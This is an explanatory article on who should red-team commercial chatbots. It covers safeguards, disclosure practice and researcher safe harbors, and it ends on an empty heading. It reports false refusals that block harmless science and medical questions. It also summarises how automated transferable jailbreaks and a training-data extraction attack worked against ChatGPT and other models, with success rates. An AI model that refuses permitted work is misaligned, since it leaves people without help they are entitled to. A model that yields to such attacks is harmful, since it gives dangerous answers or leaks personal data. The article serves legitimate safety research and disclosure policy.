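# Who should evaluate the safety of commercial chatbots, and the role of independent academic red-teaming

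## How chatbot safeguards are tested, and by whom

A commercial chatbot is a large language model, a program trained to write using vast amounts of text, that a company offers to the public through a website, an app or a programming interface. Well-known examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The knowledge that lets a chatbot help a chemistry student could also help somebody make a weapon, so companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Testers try to get past these protections to find weak points before somebody with bad intentions does. They may work for the company, a government, an outside group under contract, or a university that has no arrangement with the company. People disagree about who should do this work because a tester's position affects how much the tester can see and whether the public learns the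 result.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. Companies combine several kinds, and refusal training comes earliest. After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for the answers that human or AI graders prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that this training changes the model's surface behavior but not its underlying capabilities, so the dangerous knowledge is still in the model.

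Filters are meant to catch what refusal training misses. Most are AI models called classifiers, which scan the user's request or the chatbot's answer for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each trained to detect one type of harm. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the chatbot toward a safer answer, or stop the answer. Anthropic also uses software to summarize many interactions over longer periods and look for patterns, because a campaign of abuse can consist of requests that each look innocent. OpenAI released GPT-5 with similar layered safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

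Account bans back up these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. The ban total covers all kinds of violations, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it is a poor measure of how many people attack the safeguards. Outside testers may also face bans, because their prompts look much like an attacker's.

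A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, which makes it far more serious than one that yields a single bad answer. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Breaking one leading system took an expert 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Protection also varied within individual systems. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas, and testers often found the safeguards in other areas much easier to get past.

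The nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found a comparable spread between companies. It ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and it estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in either would cost more than $14,000. A chatbot can pass this test and still fail the British one, because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker with a fixed toolkit, whereas the institute gave its experts time to keep working on a system until they got in.

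### What red-teaming means

Both exercises are examples of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, divides an AI exercise into four steps. The organizers pick a team and set its objectives; the team writes attack prompts and enters them; somebody checks which prompts produced harmful output; and the organizers act on the findings and perhaps publish them. Whereas a benchmark test gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, red-teamers change their prompts as they go and follow up whatever seems to be working. This makes it hard to compare one exercise with another.

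*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows how widely the term "red-teaming" is applied. It surveys 104 research papers and collects public accounts of six exercises on early chatbots and other language models, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. In some exercises, crowdworkers or visitors to a live event spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In others, experts probed a model for six or seven months before its release, and some exercises used one language model to generate attacks on another. Some organizers named a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, but most asked testers to look for "harmful" behavior in general. Testers short of time tended to focus on areas where harmful answers were easy to produce, which left the harder areas unexamined. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of failures. All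 six found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Their six cases, known only from what companies chose to disclose, are weak evidence about a whole industry, and releasing the model after repairs may have been the right decision each time. The same six exercises also exposed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Companies do sometimes hold a product back. FAR.AI noted in July 2026 that a leading lab had recently delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. The complaint about the term "red-teaming" is harder to answer. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that a company "red-teamed" its chatbot unless it also specifies who attacked the chatbot, for how long, with what access, and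 what the company did about the findings.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by the company's own testers, acknowledges that many questions about method remain open and that some skepticism about the results is healthy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on technical weaknesses in models and neglect the people and institutions around them. Even a well-run test needs a standard for judging its results, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

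### Five kinds of tester

The people who do this testing fall into five groups. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, and individual agreements differ.

| Tester | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The company | The company | Any level, including the model's internals | The company |
| Contracted evaluators | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | Depends on the agreement | A programming interface, often before release; sometimes more | Both sides, on agreed terms |
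| Governments | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever the company grants, or the public product | The government, within any agreement with the company |
| Paid members of the public | The company or a contest organizer, often by open call | The company or the organizer | The public product or a programming interface, often for a limited time | The organizer, through its rules |
| Independent researchers | The researchers themselves | Universities, grants, nonprofits | The public product and its programming interface | The researchers |

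The company's own testers can start earliest and see the most, but they are not independent. Feffer and colleagues warned that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because doing so would conflict with the company's interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to make it happen.

Contracted evaluators are outside organizations that test a chatbot on terms agreed with its developer. They include research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as commercial red-teaming firms. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organizations run red-teaming exercises, interviewed staff from such firms, among others. A few contracted evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, place their own staff inside the developer's company with access to internal systems.

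A government can test a chatbot with the company's cooperation and still decide for itself what to tell the public. The AI Security Institute reported that one system's safeguards took 10 minutes to break and another's took seven hours, about a fortyfold difference in effort. It did not name the systems, so readers could not tell which product had the weaker safeguards. FAR.AI named all four companies whose systems it tested.

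Members of the public earn money testing chatbots as crowdworkers, in contests, or through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. A flaw here is any reportable failure of an AI system, including a harmful answer. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, treats public red-teaming as a complement to expert work because a larger and more varied crowd will try things that specialists would not.

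An independent researcher is one the developer does not select, pay or bind by contract. The researcher doesn't need the company's approval for the topic or the paper, but does need an account, which the company can close. Ofcom listed as one obstacle to good testing that some researchers and civil society groups could not run their own assessments. A campaign has since pressed companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

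The table shows a rough trade-off between testers' access and their freedom to publish. Those who can publish most freely have only the access that any customer has.

### What each level of access can show

Anyone can test a chatbot's public version with all its safeguards running. This is the right way to find out whether the safeguards hold, because the tester faces what a real attacker would face. But it cannot show what the model would do without the safeguards, and it happens too late to influence the release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of messages can also leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

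A programming interface, or API, lets testers send prompts from their own software, often with control over settings such as how random the answers are. FAR.AI's ranking rests on several hundred thousand prompts, too many to type by hand. If the company gives testers API access before release, they may catch a problem while there is still time to act on it. But they cannot cover the practically endless range of possible prompts. Failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists, and a more skilled team might have found one in the same model.

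Some testers receive a version without safeguards, which the developer makes by leaving out refusal training or switching off the filters. They can see what the model is capable of, and therefore how much the safeguards have to prevent. They can also switch the filters on and off to work out which layer stopped a given request. However, these tests don't show how hard it would be for an ordinary user to reach the same capability. Companies limit access to such versions because they are dangerous in the wrong hands. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it kept Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, for trusted organizations, according to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

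Internal records include descriptions of the training data, the company's own test results, logs and filter settings. An evaluator can use them to check the company's public claims and look for dangers that its staff never tested. Records alone are weak evidence of how the finished product behaves under attack, and companies often hand over very little. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues propose a scale on which such an assurance counts as minimal disclosure and full test reports and transcripts rank highest. An evaluator might also examine the model's inner computations, which can expose behavior that prompting misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to both internal records and inner computations as highly limited, and says that outside access in general depends on the developer's discretion.

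Outside evaluators' time is also limited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones. University researchers have an advantage here because they have no launch deadline and can study a public product for months.

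### Reporting a jailbreak

A tester who finds a weakness must decide whom to tell, and when. Software security settled long ago on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or announced delay. The developer uses the interval to write and distribute a repair, called a patch, so that users have some protection by the time attackers read about the problem. The *CVD Guide* from the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988, describes the process. After nearly three decades of practice, the center's staff still saw no single right answer to the hard cases. CPO Magazine reported that American, Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity agencies recently issued joint advice on running a disclosure program, including how a company should assign each bug an identifier in the shared public catalogue.

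AI developers have adopted the idea of coordinated disclosure from software security, but not the procedures that support it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI flaws as largely ad hoc. This is partly because a jailbreak is a different kind of flaw from a software bug.

A jailbreak exploits behavior that the model learned from data, so a developer can't fix it by rewriting particular lines of code, as programmers usually can with an ordinary bug. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed that machine-learning flaws in general are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary bugs, though they can be easy to exploit. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter against the reported attack, but the fix may be only partial, because a reworded version may still get through. A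 developer that has released the model's files for anyone to download cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

Fixing a jailbreak can also make a chatbot less useful. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that developers who keep fixing vulnerabilities may end up with a chatbot that declines ordinary medical questions. Tests of Claude Fable 5 suggest how common such false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, can be. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the firm Vals AI in which an older Claude model answered whatever Fable 5 refused. This arrangement scored 93.18 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but the score fell to 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. These are exam questions, so most of the refusals were presumably false. Across Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the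 score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. False refusals mainly affect people who work in biology, chemistry and the other fields that the safeguards monitor most closely, and a company may have legitimate reasons to leave a reported jailbreak partly open for their sake.

An attack on one company's chatbot may also work on its competitors' because developers build chatbots by similar methods, whereas a software bug is often confined to one vendor's code. FAR.AI recombined one stock of attack components, some of them from public forums, and got hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of the four models it tested and none against the two strongest. An attack that one company has already blocked may therefore still work on a rival's product. If a researcher warns only the first company, the others are exposed on the day of publication, but warning all of them puts a working attack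 into many more hands before anyone has a fix.

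## Two university disclosures of 2023: advance notice and a 90-day wait

In 2023 two research teams warned companies before publishing attacks on commercial chatbots. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gave several companies a few days' notice. A second team, mostly from Google DeepMind, gave OpenAI 90 days. The longer wait did more to contain the attack, but neither was long enough to remove the underlying weakness.

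### Carnegie Mellon's automated jailbreaks

The first case began with open models, whose files anyone can download and study. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, both professors at Carnegie Mellon, worked with the doctoral student Andy Zou and a former student, Zifan Wang, to write software that searches for jailbreaks automatically. It worked on Meta's open chatbot. The team had not set out to attack commercial products, but according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to everyone's surprise it worked there too. Fredrikson concluded that a company can't protect a chatbot by keeping the model's files secret, because attackers can practice on smaller models that are free to download.

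Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, measured the attack's effect on 388 harmful requests. They tried several attack prompts on each request and counted a success if any worked. The success rate was 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and 46.9 percent for the newer GPT-4. It was 66 percent for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2. Without the attack, none of these models complied with more than 8 percent of the requests.

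These figures are a poor ranking of the companies' safeguards. The team had developed its attacks largely on open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to transfer better between related models. Zou and colleagues made this point themselves. The Center for AI Safety was less careful in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, which described safety controls as "almost useless" against the attack. That description is hard to reconcile with the result for Claude 2, although the team also got harmful answers from that model after some extra manual work. The center had supplied the computing power, and two of the researchers were affiliated with it. Independent researchers don't answer to the developer, but they and their institutions still benefit from a striking result.

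The paper came out on Thursday, July 27, 2023. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week", so the companies had a few days' notice at most. The paper's own statement also lists Meta, although a warning was of little use for models that people had already downloaded.

Zou and colleagues released their code with the paper and defended the decision in an ethics statement. They wrote that the techniques were simple and that similar ones had already appeared in the research literature, so any determined team would eventually have found the attack. They added that people were already sharing plenty of handwritten jailbreaks, so one more source would do little extra harm "for the time being". They expected the danger to grow as companies let language models act on their own, and wanted the problem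 understood before then.

The argument from existing jailbreaks is the better of the two. WIRED found the answers the team had obtained fairly generic, and a person who wanted such answers in 2023 had other ways to get them. The argument that somebody else would have found the attack is weaker, because working code saves an attacker the effort of finding it. Metz reported that the team printed some of its attack prompts and withheld others to limit misuse. But anyone able to run the published code could make more, so withholding them mainly slowed down people without technical skills.

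The companies' replies were vague, and none promised a fix by a specific date. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Anthropic's interim policy head, Michael Sellitto, said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and admitted, "There is more work to be done." Google said it had built important guardrails into Bard, its chatbot at the time, and would keep improving them.

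Despite the advance notice, the companies had not blocked all the published examples by the time the paper appeared. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a blog post that day, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that he had tried one of them on ChatGPT and it worked exactly as described. WIRED reported the following week that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the attacks printed in the paper. Kolter then sent the magazine some new ones that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

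### ChatGPT's leaked training data

The second case started by accident in the same month. According to the team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated paper on July 11, 2023, when he noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely. The team did not understand what it had found until July 31, when it compared ChatGPT's output with a public collection of text that developers use for training and found long matching passages. ChatGPT was reproducing parts of its training data word for word, including some people's contact details.

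The team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper on August 30 and discussed the attack with the company. It chose to wait 90 days because that period is standard in software security, and published on November 28. It also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models it had studied.

In early August, before the team had contacted OpenAI, several other people had noticed the same odd behavior, and at least one had posted about it online. They did not realize that the text was training data. Any of them might have worked it out during the 90 days, and a tester who agrees to wait always runs this risk.

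Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. They estimated that someone who spent more could recover at least ten times as much, and that ChatGPT had memorized about a gigabyte of text. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9 percent of the outputs they checked for it.

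Proving that the outputs were memorized training data took far more work than the attack did. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches, which took three weeks on one very large computer. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had caught only 70. Outsiders can show that a model has memorized public text, but they have no good way to check for memorized text that isn't public.

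Reporters who tried the attack after publication got different results. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* describes a test in which ChatGPT gave out a person's name and Skype ID. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the leak. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, the reporter found that the model still strayed from the prompt when accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, though he couldn't tell whether the text was training data. The same model showed no leak through OpenAI's own programming interface, and GPT-4 blocked the attempt. OpenAI did not answer Engadget's questions, and CPO Magazine found no public statement from the company. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had patched the flaw on August 30, but that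 was the day the company received the draft.

Within a week of publication, ChatGPT began flagging the request used in the attack as a violation of its terms of service, 404 Media reported on December 4. The news site Neowin found no explicit ban on the request in those terms. OpenAI had good reason to block the request, but labeling it a violation made it awkward for others to check the repair, because doing so now looked like misconduct.

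Mark Breitenbach and Adrian Wood checked OpenAI's filter while working on security at Dropbox, a file-storage company that pays OpenAI for the models behind some of its features. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reported that the filter covered only the form of the attack that the original paper had emphasized. A close variant got past it and drew memorized text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the second of which the original paper had not tested in this way. Dropbox told OpenAI on January 24, 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, confirmed the findings, and by January 29 had widened the filter to stop the variant. It then let Dropbox publish on March 19, about five weeks before the 90 days ended.

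### Blocking an attack and repairing a weakness

The DeepMind and university team had predicted something like the Dropbox result. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between a vulnerability, which is a weakness open to attack, and an exploit, which is a particular attack on it. The researchers compare this with a badly built website that lets visitors slip commands to its database. A filter can block the phrase used in the last attack, but the database will still run a command phrased some other way. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was one odd request, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorized large amounts of text and could be made to stop acting as a chatbot.

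Repairing that vulnerability would mean changing how developers build models. Memorization happens during the first and most expensive stage of training, when the model learns from general text. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had run through the same data many times, which makes a cheaper model perform better but also makes it memorize more. Removing duplicate passages from the data is a common remedy, but it had reduced the leakage only slightly in the open models they examined. A company could apply better remedies to its next model, but it would struggle to apply any of them within 90 days to a model already in public use.

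Chat training can also hide memorization from testers. Nasr and colleagues ran the usual test for memorization on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, giving ChatGPT most of each passage and asking for the rest. ChatGPT supplied the exact ending only 3.5 percent of the time, while a sister model with no chat training did so 75 percent of the time. A tester who ran only this test on the finished chatbot would therefore have judged it nearly free of memorized text. The team recommended testing the underlying model as well as the product, but OpenAI had never released that model, so only the company or someone it gave access could test it.

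The weakness behind the Carnegie Mellon attack was even harder to repair, because nobody knew how. Researchers had been trying for about ten years to protect image-recognition systems from similar attacks. Their best method was to attack a model during training and teach it the right response each time. Zou and colleagues noted that companies almost never use such defenses, because the defenses take a lot of computing power, make the system worse at its ordinary work, and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks. They were also pessimistic about filters, which had "universally failed" in image recognition.

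Some experts thought this was a reason to stop relying on the model's own behavior. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WIRED that it was too late to keep AI out of the hands of people with bad intentions. He wanted safety researchers to put more effort into protecting likely targets, such as social networks that might fill up with AI-generated disinformation. This approach makes sense for disinformation, which needs an audience to do harm, but it helps less with instructions for a weapon, because most of the danger is in the answer itself.

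Later attacks suggest that both repairs were partial. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2023 paper, describes two attacks instead of one and reports thousands of passages recovered from ChatGPT and similar products. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang et al. (2024) developed a jailbreak on an open model, as the Carnegie Mellon team had done, and then used it on OpenAI's newer products. It succeeded 76 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 48 percent against o1-preview, more than a year after OpenAI had learned of this type of attack.

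### Did notice help, and did it matter who gave it?

OpenAI had roughly thirty times as long to prepare for the training-data paper as for the jailbreak paper, and it used at least some of that time. Nasr and colleagues thank the company for helping to mitigate the flaw, and several attempts to repeat the attack at publication failed, whereas Willison's attempt at the jailbreak in July had worked at once. OpenAI still did not produce a filter that caught close variants of the attack or covered every route to the model.

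Differences between the two flaws limit the comparison. As far as the team could tell, the leak affected only ChatGPT, so there was one company to warn and one odd request to block. The jailbreak method worked on several companies' products and could produce new attacks faster than anyone could block them. Kolter knew of no fix that a longer wait would have allowed. Still, the three companies had blocked the published examples by the following week, so delaying publication by another week might have avoided the days when anyone could copy a working attack from the paper. But press coverage may have made the companies hurry, and two cases cannot settle how deadlines affect a company's incentives.

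The leak exposed people whose phone numbers or addresses had ended up in the training data, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. Unlike users of faulty software, they had no patch to install. Delaying publication protected them only if OpenAI closed the leak, and publishing gave them little they could act on.

The researchers' employer may not fully explain why the second case went smoothly. Seven of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and OpenAI could hardly ignore a major competitor's research lab. But OpenAI also thanked the Carnegie Mellon team, whose original four members came from the university and the Center for AI Safety. (Nasr and his DeepMind colleague Nicholas Carlini appear as authors on a later version of that paper, but the university's July announcement doesn't mention them.) Dropbox, a large but otherwise ordinary customer, got a filter update within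 five days. None of the three groups reported a ban or a legal threat. But all of them had the backing of a well-known institution, so their experience doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a student working alone.

An industry job did bring other advantages, such as several years' experience with similar projects. It also brought a possible conflict of interest, because the DeepMind authors were independent of OpenAI but worked for its competitor. A skeptical reader might have questioned their statement that the attack worked on no other commercial model they had tested. Their later conduct is reassuring, because Nasr and colleagues went on to test Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025). They found that it departed from its expected output in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, and that about 0.35 percent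 of the resulting text was training data.

### How such attacks fare now

The training-data attack is now much less effective. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* describes a 2025 retest that combined it with a newer way of getting past filters. The attack failed on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini but still made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash deviate from its normal responses, two years after Google employees had helped discover the behavior in a competitor's product. The researchers did not try to recover training data from Gemini 2.5 Flash because the yield from an earlier Gemini model suggested that it would be too expensive to be worthwhile.

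For jailbreaks, the answer depends on the company and the type of harm. A May 2026 feature in The Spokesman-Review described a 2025 test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania that cost less than $50 and concentrated on misinformation. The attacks succeeded every time on chatbots from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80 percent of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* is more encouraging. It reports that everyday users now rarely get past the safeguards of company-hosted models, though determined experts still can.

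The best evidence on recent models is the FAR.AI ranking, which also used automated attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, which would have surprised many people in 2023, when Kolter could produce working attacks by the thousand. The other two models were easy to break. Companies can evidently make automated attacks much harder, even though they have not found a complete fix. Fable 5's false refusals suggest that these defenses may also have the drawback Zou and colleagues expected.

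## The campaign to protect independent testers from bans and lawsuits

A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Testers without a well-known institution behind them had more reason to worry about this than the teams of 2023. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), 23 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people for honest research. Most of the researchers worked at universities, including MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and several had published jailbreaks, so they had direct experience of the problem and also stood to benefit from the protection they proposed.

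### The companies' rules in early 2024

Companies that sell chatbots publish usage policies listing what customers may not do, and their terms of service make these policies binding. The rules are meant to stop abuse, but testers break them too, because they have to produce a forbidden answer to show that a safeguard has failed. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the published research on jailbreaks broke the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney. They also compared the policies of these six companies and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. The table gives some of their findings.

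| Company | Promise not to sue | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a request | Lets users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None found | No | In part | No |
| Inflection | None found | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its discretion | No | No | No |
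| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allows attacks if testers report the results | No | No | No |

OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbor, partly because of the campaign. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its promise in late January 2024 to cover "academic model safety research", although the researchers still found the scope unclear. The promises from Anthropic and Meta covered ordinary security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Both companies also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's opinion of their motives.

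Some companies also offered researcher access programs, which give approved applicants free credits or greater access to a model. OpenAI and Meta had such programs, and Anthropic had a limited one. Longpre and colleagues welcomed them but thought them a poor substitute for protection from bans and lawsuits. Companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. Companies that choose who evaluates them can also favor researchers who share their outlook, although the paper reports only impressions of this and gives no acceptance figures.

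### Suspended accounts and research that never happened

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work. Midjourney did this most often. Their paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many cases there were or whether any of the suspensions were justified.

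The paper describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He and the writer Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney could produce images very close to copyrighted work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned Southen twice after he first reported his results. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney closed those as well and kept the subscription fees. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

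*MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Ernie, the chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because it worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated attempts led to suspensions. The researchers ran a smaller test on Ernie instead. They also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, without reporting any trouble.

Lawsuits were a more distant threat. The paper names no AI company that had sued a researcher over a jailbreak. Its nearest example is from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In asking the court to dismiss some of the claims, OpenAI described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT as hacking. Longpre and Kapoor raised the same example with VentureBeat. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a university, because the *Times* was gathering evidence to use against the company in court. But a researcher who read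 the filing could reasonably wonder which tests OpenAI would consider hacking.

The greatest harm may be that some research is never done, which is also the hardest harm to measure. Longpre et al. reported, from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that some researchers chose milder attacks than they would have liked or waited to see what happened to others first. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre et al. acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone the rules had scared off entirely. The conversations also left out anyone who had read the rules and seen no problem, so they show that some researchers were afraid but not how common this was.

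Most of the research was on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules, and anyone could download Llama 2 and attack it on their own computer, without an account that could be suspended. If fear of suspension explains even part of this pattern, the companies that enforce their rules most strictly will get the least outside scrutiny.

### Two promises, and what researchers would owe in return

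Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors, one against lawsuits and one against account bans, because a promise not to sue is little use to a researcher who has lost access to the chatbot.

The legal safe harbor deals with two American laws. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue somebody who uses its computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. A company that adopted the safe harbor would promise not to use either law against good-faith research. It would also waive the parts of its terms that forbid such research, and speak up for the researcher if somebody else sued. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

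Companies cannot protect testers from prosecution. In some places, producing certain kinds of content is a crime whatever the purpose, which is a particular risk for people testing image and video generators. The researchers therefore asked governments to issue their own guidance or protections.

The technical safe harbor deals with bans. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it had closed by mistake. It would set up a clear appeals process and have independent reviewers consider applications for access. It could not turn down a project because the results might hurt its interests.

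In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across private data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete all copies. They would also have to keep the details of any flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under this last duty, the team that extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 would have easily qualified for protection, but the Carnegie Mellon team that published the same year would probably have lost it unless the companies had agreed to a shorter wait. The proposed safe harbor therefore limits researchers' freedom to decide when to publish. That limit is reasonable when a company can repair the flaw within the waiting period, but the Carnegie Mellon attack had no known repair.

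### Could attackers pose as researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that people who want dangerous help could not gain protection simply by calling themselves researchers, because the legal safe harbor depends on what people do, and reviewers judge this afterwards. Somebody who sold a jailbreak, or used one to plan an attack, would have broken the conditions and would not be protected. This argument is convincing for lawsuits. The terms of service are unlikely to deter a person planning a serious crime, so a company gives up very little deterrence by promising not to sue people who report what they find.

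It is harder to protect testers from bans than from lawsuits. A company can wait to sue until the facts are clear, but closing an account can stop an attack in progress. If the company leaves a suspicious account open and reviews it a month later, the user may already have the answer they wanted. The paper suggests two ways to address this.

One proposal is to have universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. Each body would receive its own access keys, hand them out to people it trusted, and answer for any misuse. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as an intermediary. The company would no longer choose individual researchers, but it could still choose which institutions to work with, and the paper warns that it might leave out the more critical ones.

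The other combines registration with appeals. Researchers would register their names, institutions, topics and timetable before they began. When the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration. They could suspend the account at once if they found none; otherwise, they would check that the prompts fitted the declared project. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and would get a decision within a set time, such as 30 days.

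These checks would be hard for an impostor to pass, because a real institution would have to vouch for a plausible project. One who did pass would gain less than the objection assumes. The draft promise covers account penalties and does not ask companies to switch off their filters, so the impostor would still have to find a jailbreak. The extra risk is that they could keep trying for longer, which matters most for systems that take many attempts to break.

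The checks would also exclude some honest testers. A reviewer would ask whether the account belonged to someone at a recognized academic or research institution, and Southen, the paper's main example, was an artist. He could have found a university partner, but the proposal does the least for people without connections, who are the most likely to need protection. The paper says it should engage more with counterarguments and that the trade-offs need more evidence. No company has published a trial showing how often vetted researchers misuse their access.

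### The open letter and the copyright petition

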